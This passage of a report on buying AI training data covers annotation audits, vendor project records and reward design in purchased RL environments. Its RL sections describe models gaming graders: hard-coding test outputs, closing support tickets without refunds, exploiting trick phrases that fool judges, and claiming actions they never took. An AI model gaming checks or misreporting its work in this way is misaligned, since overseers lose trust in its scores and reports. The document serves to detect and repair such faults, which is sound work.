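| No vendor boxes | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Bicycle next to a person | 500 | 200 | 1,200 | 24 |
| More than ten people | 1,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 120 |
| Dark or wet | 2,000 | 100 | 400 | 12 |
| All others | 5,500 | 100 | 440 | 4 |

The auditors should work from the buyer's specification and have no access to the vendor's labels or training notes. Three auditors in turn mark every person, then one draws the boxes and another checks them. Three people then choose each label independently, without being shown a suggestion. At the speeds recorded for Cityscapes, and allowing double time for labeling without suggestions, this would take about 34 hours.

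Software compares the two sets of labels and sends every disagreement to a referee, who sees both versions without knowing which is the vendor's. The referee also sees boxes that only the vendor drew, which shows how many people the auditors overlooked. Each confirmed error goes into one class:

| Error class | Definition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing person | The specification requires a box and the vendor drew none | 2% of all people, and 4% in any stratum with vendor boxes |
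| Misplaced box | IoU below 0.7 with the referee's box | 3% of boxes, counted together with wrong labels |
| Wrong label | The label breaks a written rule | 3% of boxes, and 3% for people touching a bicycle |
| Extra box | The box is empty or duplicates another | 1% of boxes |
| Unclear rule | The specification does not settle the case | No penalty, and the buyer issues a ruling |

The stratum limits and the limit on extra boxes go beyond version 1.0 of the specification, so the two sides would have to agree on them before production.

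Scaling each stratum up to its full size gives an estimate of about 1,770 missing people out of 50,250, or 3.5%.

Because errors cluster within images, the buyer should calculate each confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole images rather than single boxes. If clustering doubled the variance, the overall interval would run from about 2.6% to 4.5%.

If the entire interval is below the limit, the buyer accepts the work, and if it is entirely above, the vendor has to redo it. If the interval includes the limit, the auditors check more images once, and the buyer decides based on the new estimate. Here the delivery fails the overall limit of 2%. Crowded images, where the labels miss 8% of people, clearly fail the stratum limit as well. Dark or wet images have a miss rate of 3%, but the interval runs from about 0.6% to 5.4%, so the auditors need to check more of them.

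The vendor should search all 1,000 crowded images again, not only the 100 in the sample, and the buyer should then audit a fresh sample. If the miss rate in crowded images fell to 2%, the overall rate would be about 1.7% and the delivery would pass. The vendor pays to fix labels that broke a written rule, and the buyer pays for changes required by a new ruling.

The buyer shouldn't simply replace the vendor's labels with a quick second opinion. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) tested several low-quality correction methods, including one that asked 11 people a single question, whether a boxed object was a pedestrian. That method introduced several hundred new errors, and the low-quality methods together added more errors than they removed. Asking separately whether the object was a human and what the person was doing gave better labels but took about 50% longer.

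## How developers revise instructions and coverage with a vendor: project records

When an audit turns up a recurring error, the buyer has to decide whether to rewrite the instructions, retrain the annotators or order different data. The most detailed accounts of how developers make this decision come from research teams writing about their own projects. These teams know things that outsiders can't observe, such as how often they met the vendor. But they choose what to report, and a team whose data collection failed is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

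### Meta's weekly routine for SAM 3

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in an image or video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) explain in an appendix to the *SAM 3* paper how they worked with the vendor whose annotators checked and drew the outlines.

The vendor gave each annotator two days of training, followed by practice tasks. Annotators started real work only after the vendor's reviewers or Meta's researchers had approved their practice annotations. During production, the reviewers checked between 5% and 20% of the work, depending on the difficulty of the task, and about 10% on average. The researchers also checked small samples and met the vendor every week to discuss common mistakes. Between meetings, the vendor entered doubtful cases in a shared spreadsheet, and the researchers replied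 with the annotation they wanted. The researchers added new edge cases to the guidelines, and the vendor trained its annotators on each new version.

In the street project, an annotator who wasn't sure how to label a person pushing a bicycle could have used such a spreadsheet to get one ruling for both teams. But the team leaders were sure of their opposite answers, and people don't ask about cases they think they understand. So the researchers also need to check samples themselves, including work from every team.

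Carion and colleagues report that the routine reduced repeat errors and improved the vendor's reviews, but they give no error rates from before and after. Repeat errors could have fallen even without the weekly meetings, because during the same months the annotators gained experience and the outlines that the model proposed for them to check improved with each retraining. To find out whether the routine helped, a buyer could give a new guideline to a random half of the vendor's teams a week before the other half, and compare the two groups' error rates during that week.

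Even with this much contact, annotators often disagreed about questions such as whether the outline of a "person" includes a backpack, or whether a person in a painting counts. For part of the test data, three annotators worked independently, and the researchers compared their answers using the same 100-point score they use for models. Two annotators picked at random scored 55.5 against each other, and the best-matching pair for each item scored 76.2. A buyer should measure this disagreement before writing an accuracy target into a contract, because a target above what careful people can agree on can't be met.

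### Revising a specification before full production

*AIMS.AU* (Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller record of how a specification develops before the main work begins. An Australian law requires large companies to publish statements about modern slavery in their supply chains. The team collected 5,731 of these statements and needed annotators to pick out every sentence with information the law requires. The law doesn't define what counts as relevant, so the researchers consulted the Attorney-General's Department and turned seven legal criteria into eleven questions.

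The researchers then alternated small rounds of annotation with revisions to the specification. Annotators could answer "unclear" if they explained why, and in the early rounds these explanations helped the team find confusing instructions. The researchers wanted a final version that reduced inconsistency without overloading the annotators or costing too much, and it came with many examples. For instance, a company's report that it has updated its whistleblowing policy counts as describing an action against slavery, but announcing a "zero-tolerance approach" doesn't.

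The hired annotators trained on 20 statements that the researchers had annotated themselves. They started with three easy questions, such as whether somebody had signed the statement, and the researchers checked ten finished statements a week. Ten is far too small a sample to estimate an error rate, since the true rate could still be about 26% even if all ten were correct. But the checks were mainly meant to provide regular feedback, and ten statements are enough for that.

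For the eight harder questions, two annotators read each statement, and a third person corrected the result if their chosen sentences overlapped too little. Overlap, measured as intersection over union, averaged 0.73 and ranged by question from 0.94 for consulting other companies in the group to 0.53 for reducing risk. Some questions were evidently still less clear than others after the revisions. These scores come from the main production work, so they don't measure how much agreement improved between the first version of the specification and the last.

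The team used the hired annotators' labels for training and had its own experts label another 100 statements for validating and testing models. This avoids the risk of using one vendor's labels for both. Long statements often took more than 45 minutes to annotate, so to limit costs, the company answered the harder questions only for statements shorter than 15 pages, which made up 82% of the total. As a result, a model trained on these labels gets little practice with long documents.

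### Deciding when annotators are ready

OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in a 2022 paper. The screening test for applicants included comparing their judgements with the researchers' own. In its 2023 paper on the Llama 2 models, Meta reported that data from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different model performance. Meta didn't say which vendors did better or by how much, so the finding supports testing vendors but doesn't help developers choose one.

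Checking each annotator individually is harder when there are thousands. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes how another Meta team did this for Community Alignment, a dataset that first appeared in July 2025. It now contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Annotators chose whichever of four chatbot replies they preferred, so the researchers had no correct answers to check against.

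The annotators worked in groups of 500 from the same country and language, and each completed ten training tasks. About 9.4% of these were attention tests, in which only one reply was relevant to the request. In one test, the request was for a school science essay, and the three irrelevant replies were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. A group could start the main collection only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its written explanations as medium or high quality.

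The team removed anyone who failed two attention tests. But each person did only ten training tasks and saw about one attention test on average, so few could have failed two at this stage. The rule for the whole group is more informative, because 500 people produce about 470 test results, but it is still fairly lenient. If attentive people pass 99% of the tests and people who click at random pass 25%, a group would pass 85% of the tests even if 19% of its members clicked at random.

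A buyer therefore needs further checks on individuals. During the main collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them or seemed to have used AI. Across the whole project they removed more than 350 people. The paper has no comparison with data collected without these checks, so it's unclear whether they made the preferences more reliable.

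More recent papers describe their work with vendors in more detail than the Llama 2 paper did, but they omit much that another buyer would want to know. Zhang and colleagues give hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on country and education, while Carion and colleagues say only that the vendor set an hourly wage. Neither team's account of its quality checks names a vendor or gives the share of checked annotations that were wrong.

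### Missing people and missing answers

The explanations were meant to improve quality, but they also reduced coverage. Annotators had to write them in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them, and the vendor screened applicants for some knowledge of English. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people who speak no English.

The researchers gave the vendor targets for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The vendor could usually invite suitable people, but not all of them finished the work. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, so some of their work was late or incomplete. A contract should therefore set targets for completed work in each group, and the buyer should test the software with the people it most needs to reach.

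The team collected data in April and May 2025, then ran a second round in September and October aimed at groups the first had missed. It then selected 2,215 people so that the sample's proportions by age, gender and ethnicity were within ten percentage points of the targets. It could not match the targets for education as closely.

The answers that annotators choose from can also lack variety. Someone who tells a chatbot about a loss may want a reply that draws on their faith. If all the replies offered are secular, no choice among them can reveal that preference. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models everyday questions and looked for replies expressing traditional values, such as the importance of religion and family. When they took four replies from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional one. When they asked a model to write four replies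 representing diverse values, 60% did.

The researchers then tested whether this affected training. They used the same questions each time but changed where the replies came from, and had GPT-4o pick the most traditional reply in every set. They trained a small Llama model on these choices, then compared its answers with those of the original model. The share of comparisons in which the trained model was the more traditional was:

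| Source of the replies | Share |
|---|---|
| One model, in the usual way | 49% |
| 21 models, in the usual way | 56% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% |

A share of 50% would mean that training made no difference. Because an AI judge made the choices, the experiment shows what a model can learn from each set of replies, not how well people would label them. It is still stronger evidence than the account of the quality checks because it compares alternatives. The buyer supplies the replies, so more annotators or better reviewers could not have solved this problem.

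### How SAM 3's data grew in four phases

For SAM 3, coverage meant having enough kinds of objects and scenes. Each unit of work was an image paired with a phrase. One model suggested phrases for an image, and another outlined the matching objects. An annotator accepted or rejected each outline, and a second annotator checked whether any matching object was missing. If so, a third added or corrected outlines by hand.

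| Phase | Main change | Data added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People checked the outlines and whether any objects were missing | 4.3 million image-phrase pairs |
| 2 | AI verifiers took over many of the checks | 122 million pairs |
| 3 | The team expanded to 15 datasets and rarer objects | 19.5 million pairs |
| 4 | The team moved on to video | 134,000 video-phrase pairs |

The first phase used randomly chosen web images and produced millions of human decisions to accept or reject an outline. The researchers used these decisions to train AI verifiers for the second phase. Each verifier is a model that takes an image, a phrase and the proposed outlines, and answers the same multiple-choice question as a human checker. People could then concentrate on the image-phrase pairs that failed.

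To measure the verifiers' accuracy, the researchers took items that several people had checked, set aside one person's answer and treated the majority answer among the others as correct. The AI verifier matched the majority on 77.7% of outline checks, and the set-aside answer matched it on 75%. On checks for missing objects, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. The verifiers were about as good as one annotator at predicting what other annotators would decide. If most annotators overlook the same kind of object, a verifier that has learned to overlook it too is scored as correct.

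The team also timed four ways of annotating the same food and drink images, a subject on which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained. The table gives the average number of seconds of human work per pair:

| Method | Object absent | Object present | SAM 3's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person draws everything | 71 | 236 | 90 |
| One person starts from proposed outlines | 70 | 205 | 86 |
| People do the three tasks separately | 30 | 207 | 50 |
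| AI verifiers check and people correct | 6 | 152 | 23 |

AI verifiers cut the average time from 50 to 23 seconds, which roughly doubled throughput. Much of the gain came from the unusual mix of data, because 88.5% of the pairs named an object that wasn't in the image. If only half did, the average would fall from about 119 to 79 seconds, and throughput would rise by half. Splitting the work into three simple tasks had already saved a lot of time without any AI verifiers. The researchers did not directly compare the quality of the finished labels from the four methods, but inferred from the verifiers' accuracy that it was similar.

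In the third phase, the team used a catalogue of 22.4 million concepts, built from the public database Wikidata, to find which kinds of object its data lacked. The team also searched for crowded scenes and very small objects. In a new subject area, the verifier that judged outlines usually did as well as people straight away, but the verifier that checked for missing objects first needed a few thousand new human examples.

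For video, the researchers concentrated human effort on crowded clips where the model was likely to lose track of an object. Annotators worked about 40% slower when they started from the model's proposals than when they started from scratch, but they outlined 9% more objects. A buyer can't assume that machine suggestions will save time on a new kind of data.

SAM 3's score on the main image test rose from 21.4 after the second phase to 54.4 after the third. The third phase covered a wider range of subjects, but it also added 1.7 billion pairs labelled entirely by AI, another 137 million from existing datasets, and seven rounds of retraining, so the overall scores don't show how much each change contributed.

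A separate experiment with a smaller version of the model isolated the effect of the checked data from the first three phases. The score was 23.7 with existing datasets alone and 45.5 with all the checked data added. Adding a random 1% of the checked data produced almost half of that gain, and adding 20% produced about 85%. A buyer can measure the same effect by ordering data in stages and training on each new total, then stop when the expected gain from another batch no longer justifies its price.

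### Hard negatives

A negative is a phrase for something that isn't in the image. "Submarine" is an easy negative for a photograph of a grey Siamese cat, because almost any model will correctly outline nothing. "Tabby cat" is a hard negative if the model outlines the Siamese cat by mistake.

The SAM 3 team produced hard negatives automatically. Software took a phrase that matched the image and looked up related concepts in the catalogue, and a language model suggested others that looked similar. For the Siamese cat, the catalogue might return "tabby cat", "dog" and "Chihuahua". The software kept a phrase only if the current version of SAM 3, when given that phrase, outlined roughly the same area as the original object. A person or an AI verifier then had to confirm there was no tabby elsewhere in the picture, because otherwise the new label would teach the model to ignore a real one.

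To measure the benefit, Carion and colleagues trained versions of the smaller model with different numbers of hard negatives per image:

| Hard negatives per image | Recognition score | Outline score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The recognition score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a model judges whether an object is in the image. Suppose 84% of the phrases in a test are absent, about the same as in the team's public test set, and a model detects 90% of those that are present. A score of 0.44 would mean false alarms on about 31% of the absent phrases, and 0.68 would mean about 11%. The first five hard negatives brought three-quarters of the improvement. The outlines hardly changed, as expected, since a negative has no object to outline.

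The test also contained many hard negatives, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary photographs. The experiment had no version with 30 easy negatives per image, so some of the gain could have come from training on more absent phrases of any kind, although easy ones would probably have taught the model little.

For the street project, hard negatives would include statues, shop mannequins and coats hanging in windows. Images with these left unboxed are cheap to label and could prevent false alarms. The vendor needs to know that the missing boxes are deliberate, or its reviewers may send the images back as unfinished.

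### A procedure for improving coverage

These projects suggest a four-step procedure, although none of the teams tested it as a whole. As an example with invented figures, suppose the street project's buyer has trained a model and runs it on 20,000 new images.

1. Find failures. Reviewers label a random sample of the images and compare it with the model's output. They also search for situations on a list drawn up in advance, such as wheelchair users and skateboarders, because a random sample may contain none.
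2. Group the failures by cause. Of 300 failures, 120 involve people with bicycles at dusk, 80 involve electric scooters and 60 involve crowds. In the other 40, the model was right and the reviewer was wrong.
3. Commission data for one group at a time. The order for dusk images asks for 2,000 people with bicycles from at least 20 locations. It also asks for 1,000 parked bicycles with nobody beside them, so that the model doesn't learn to see a person next to every bicycle.
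4. Test the retrained model on cases kept out of training. The buyer sets aside 200 people with bicycles at dusk, taken from streets that don't appear in the new order, and a sample of ordinary images in case the model has become worse at those.

The scooters should not go to the vendor yet, because the buyer first has to change the rule that labels their riders as pedestrians.

Keeping the held-out cases separate from the training data takes care, because two frames from the same drive can be almost identical. A model trained on one will do well on the other without having learned anything general. Bora and colleagues faced the same problem with companies that publish similar statements every year, so they kept all statements from related companies on the same side of the split.

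The buyer also needs a comparison to find out whether the targeted images helped. It can train a second model with 3,000 extra ordinary images in place of the targeted ones. Suppose that model misses 20% of the held-out people at dusk and the model with targeted images misses 10%. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points, so the targeted images probably helped. With only 50 cases, the interval would run from about −4 to 24 points, and the buyer couldn't tell whether they had helped.

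Developers have to repeat the procedure because a retrained model makes different mistakes. The SAM 3 team retrained its model 13 times during the second and third phases and checked new hard negatives against the current version. Developers also need to replace the held-out cases, because after several rounds of ordering data to fix the same 200 cases, a good score on them is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a new street.

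## Reward design in purchased training environments: interviews and task audits

A faulty grader in an RL environment can mis-score thousands of attempts at the same task, and training then reinforces its mistakes, whereas a wrong label in the street project affects what a model learns about one person in one image. Vendors and buyers keep most environments private, so the public evidence comes mainly from interviews with people in the trade and from audits of published tasks, many of them built like the ones vendors sell.

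### What the vendor delivers

A complete delivery has five parts. The example is an invented task for a customer-support agent:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "A customer says we charged her twice for one order. Please sort this out." |
| Simulated setting | A copy of a support desk's software, filled with invented customers, orders and payments |
| Tools | Search orders, refund or cancel a charge, send a message, close the ticket |
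| Grader | A program that inspects the records after each attempt and returns pass or fail |
| Evidence that the task can be solved | A worked solution that the grader accepts, and a record of somebody solving the task without seeing that solution |

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at vendors and AI developers for an article published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They reported that one copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task.

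Coding tasks can come with basic evidence that they are solvable. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns past code changes from public projects into tasks. It keeps a change only if at least one of the project's tests fails before the change, every such test passes afterwards, and nothing that worked before has broken. The pipeline produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 changes. This check proves that one solution passes, but it doesn't show that the grader accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones.

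On simulated websites, it is easy to misjudge even whether a task can be solved. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that its automatic checker marked tasks as solvable when a separate program and the researchers' own audit both found that they weren't. The rate of these errors was 12.4% for unverified environments and 2.3% for environments built with the paper's verification method.

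### What people in the trade report

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. The quality problem interviewees raised most consistently was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the same project that already contains the fix. One vendor's founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

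The main bottleneck was managing the people who write the tasks. Another founder said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check, and a researcher worried about contractors handing the work to language models. Barber and Denain don't count how many interviewees held each view. Vendors have a reason to stress how difficult their work is, but buyers made the same complaints. In *State of Data*, a talk about the industry, Cai (2026) says that developers each use 20 to 30 vendors because they don't trust any one of them to maintain quality at scale.

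Most of the reported prices come from the same interviews:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Vendor contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

A buyer could therefore buy four or five shared tasks for the price of one exclusive task, but its competitors could train on them too.

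The computing used to train on a task may cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate this computing cost at $2,400 per task. They assume that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) at $15 per million, or $7.50. They also assume 64 attempts per training run, or $480, and five runs that use the same task. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a task makes little sense if it wastes this computing.

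The three founded Mechanize, a vendor that sells labour-intensive tasks, and their estimate was a forecast. In August 2025 they were seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which gives $480 per task over five runs. The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a buyer can choose between cheap tasks, 40% of which turn out to be unusable, and careful ones with 5% unusable:

| | Cheap | Careful |
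|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $200 | $1,000 |
| Cost per usable task with $2,400 of computing | $4,333 | $3,579 |
| Cost per usable task with $480 of computing | $1,133 | $1,558 |

At the lower computing cost, the cheap tasks are better value, at least if the buyer can recognise the unusable ones. If the buyer misses an unusable task, it does more harm than the loss of the money spent on it.

### Why identical scores teach nothing

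The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts. It matters because a widely used training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), learns by comparing attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The algorithm makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of 64 attempts passes and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is about 0.016, so the successful attempt has a large positive advantage and each failure has a small negative one. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the algorithm doesn't make any attempt's steps more or less likely.

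If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the pass rate. At a 2% pass rate, that chance is about 15% for 8 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. This explains why several interviewees asked for a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Even 64 failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible, since a model with a 2% pass rate on the task would fail that many times in 27% of cases. A blind solve, in which a person who hasn't seen the solution attempts the task, can help settle the question. Some buyers also want a few tasks that the model always fails, because it may learn to solve them later in training. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A contract that sets a pass rate should name the model and the number of attempts, or a vendor could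 meet the target by choosing a weaker or stronger model.

### How a small grader error grows

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task and truly succeeds in 5% of them. The grader passes all 50 successes, but it also wrongly passes 3% of the 950 failures, or about 28. Some 36% of the rewarded attempts are then unearned. The share depends heavily on how hard the task is:

| Attempts that truly succeed | Rewarded attempts that are unearned |
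|---|---|
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 3% |

A grader that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be poor for the difficult ones that buyers pay most for.

How much grading errors harm training depends on whether they follow a pattern. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors using J = 1 − (share of failures wrongly passed) − (share of successes wrongly failed). If J is above zero, the paper's model predicts that training still moves towards correct answers, but more slowly. With 3% of failures passed and, say, 20% of successes failed, J is 0.77. Correct attempts are then rewarded 80% of the time and wrong ones only 3%, and the unearned rewards are spread over many different mistakes.

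*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports this with experiments that deliberately added errors to the rewards for a programming task. The best test score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5% and 0.869 when both were 30%, though each figure comes from a single run.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment on arithmetic problems, the grader wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. In another, an empty opening phrase could fool a language-model grader, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

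The 36% in the example is thus only a starting point. If the 28 unearned passes come from the same trick, training will make that trick more common, and it may also change the model's behaviour on other tasks. The evidence for this is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grader errors in long tasks with software tools, although many vendors now sell such tasks.

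### Telling a broken environment from a failing model

Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, described in 2026 the faults she keeps finding in environments:

| Fault | What happens | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A simulated sales system shows records from several minutes ago, so a sensible action scores badly | To avoid the correct procedure |
| Hard-coded answers | The model reads the tests and writes code that simply returns the expected outputs | To skip understanding the bug |
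| False resolution | Closing a support ticket earns the reward even if the customer still has the problem | To close tickets quickly |
| Incomplete reset | Changes from one attempt are still there in the next | To connect scores with actions that didn't cause them |
| Silent timeout | A slow request returns a default value instead of an error | To assume that requests always work |

Some of these faults lower the scores of good work and others raise the scores of bad work, so the pass rate alone isn't enough to detect them. A 5% pass rate may mean that the task is hard or that stale data spoils most attempts. Rounding the rewards causes a less obvious problem, because it can give an excellent attempt and a mediocre one the same score.

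*You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* describes separating environment faults from model faults by reading the full trajectories of a model's attempts. It recommends asking whether you could solve the task yourself with exactly the information the model had. If you couldn't, the environment is at fault, and more training won't help. If you could, the next step is to look for a shortcut that the grader missed. The last step is to compare at least five trajectories to see whether the model keeps failing at the same decision, which suggests that it needs more training examples of that kind of decision.

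One of her two articles lists shortcuts among environment faults, and the other lists them among training problems. The distinction matters when a buyer and vendor argue over who pays. If the specification required a refund and the grader accepts a closed ticket without one, the vendor delivered a faulty grader, whatever the model did.

She also says that if more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, the developer should repair it before doing anything else. This is one practitioner's rule, and she gives no data to support it. An environment that fails randomly 6% of the time may do less harm than one that a model can exploit in 1% of attempts. Checking the threshold takes longer than her usual review, in which she reads about ten trajectories in 90 minutes. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, a buyer would need to read 59 randomly chosen trajectories and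 find no environment failures, which would take about nine hours at her speed.

Software can narrow down which attempts people need to read. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of 147 environments, run every one to three days on 10,000 to 100,000 attempts at a time. Software searched for attempts that opened the grader's files, fetched code from outside or received more than one final result. It also flagged large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer earned partial credit. For the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment, the team reconstructed the finished work and checked what it did. Reading the highest-scoring attempts first makes sense because a successful exploit will be among them.

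How realistic the data looks may also matter. *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* argues that models notice nonsense e-mail addresses and copied templates, then take shortcuts or produce careless work. The claim is based on personal experience, without a comparison between realistic and artificial versions of the same task.

### Repairing one task, version by version

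The double-charge task shows how these checks fit together. The figures are invented.

**Version 1.** The specification requires the model to refund the second payment, inform the customer and close the ticket. The grader checks only that the ticket is closed. The task's author runs a worked solution, and it passes.

In the blind solve, a support worker who hasn't seen the solution gets the same prompt and tools. She finds two $40 charges but can't tell whether they belong to the same order. The task's author knew because he had invented the data. In version 2, he adds order numbers to the payment records, and a different support worker solves the task in ten minutes.

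**Model attempts.** A model tries version 2 64 times and passes 24 times. A pass rate of 38% looks ideal for training.

The buyer reads all 24 passing trajectories. In 20 of them, the model closed the ticket without returning any money, so only four, or 6% of all attempts, were real successes. The buyer also reads some of the failed trajectories to look for correct work that the grader rejected.

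**Repair.** In version 3, the grader looks for a $40 refund of the second charge, a message to the customer and a closed ticket.

The buyer re-tests each grader by running it on a fixed set of attempts with known correct verdicts. Some are old exploits from the trajectories, and a reviewer wrote others to test the boundaries. Every attempt except the first closes the ticket and sends a message.

| Attempt | Correct verdict | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
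|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Returns no money | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Returns no money but tells the customer it has | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds both charges | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| Refunds the second charge | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Cancels the second charge before the bank processes it | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

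Version 3 stops the exploits the model had found, but it also accepts a serious mistake and rejects a valid solution that its author hadn't thought of. Version 4 checks the result instead of the method. It requires that the customer paid exactly once and that no other customer's records changed.

Published support tasks have the same weaknesses. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the official graders of 146 airline and banking tasks from the τ²-bench test set with correct solutions, near misses and attempts that did nothing. On 33 tasks, the grader accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution with a step left out, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near misses. On another 24, the correct outcome was to leave the records unchanged, so an attempt that did nothing passed the check of the records. On 23 of these tasks there was no other check, so doing nothing earned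 full marks.

For tasks like these, the grader also has to check what the model told the customer. But when the records can answer a question, Zhang, Bai and colleagues recommend relying on them over the conversation, because a model can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. The researchers also delete one check at a time from a grader to see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the set of test attempts is too weak to show whether that check works.

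After the re-test, the buyer needs fresh attempts from the model, because replaying a saved exploit can only show that a known flaw is fixed. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an RL training run in which the model learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which caused the language model judging them to pass wrong answers. The researchers added a check on answer style and saw no more of this hacking in further training runs. They also tested the grader on altered versions of correct solutions, some still valid and some not.

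Other repairs have been less complete. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained to resist known trick phrases, but a new search found others that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time. The buyer should also store the grader's version with every score. Developers also use successful trajectories as examples for models to imitate, and without that record the 20 false successes from version 2 would end up among them.

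### SWE-bench Verified, screened in 2024 and audited in 2026

The best-documented audit examined SWE-bench, a test set whose tasks have the same parts as those in a training environment. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code, and its solution must pass hidden tests from the original repair.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated every task from 0 to 3 for unclear instructions and for unfair tests, which reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings and discarded tasks rated 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear instructions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded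 68.3% in all. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

One discarded type of task had an unfair hidden test. The bug report described a setting that the software ignored, but the test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

The screening was strict, but many faults survived it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

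| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the instructions never mention |
| Tests check features that the instructions omit | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three bugs, but the instructions describe one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and broken tasks are more common among those. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 even if all the others were sound. That is still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

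The second audit probably found more because, by 2026, reviewers could identify suspicious tasks from repeated model failures. In 2024, developers had to imagine valid solutions that a test might reject. A buyer can use the 2026 method on a purchased set by having human reviewers start with the tasks that a strong model keeps failing.

A model's success on a task built from public code is also weak evidence that the task is fair, because the model may have seen the answer in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced the setting the tests required, which it had apparently seen in training.

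METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined the opposite error, in which tests pass inadequate code. (PRs are pull requests, or proposed code changes.) Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who wrote them. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human repairs. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, while others were just badly written. A model that learns only from such tests gets no reward for readable code.

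METR found valid changes that the tests had rejected on only one of 27 tasks (95% interval: about 1% to 18%). The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may be due to this small sample and to the different criteria used. OpenAI's reviewers judged whether the tests could reject any working solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a particular change, so a working but untidy solution didn't count as valid.

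### Other audits of tasks and rubrics in 2026

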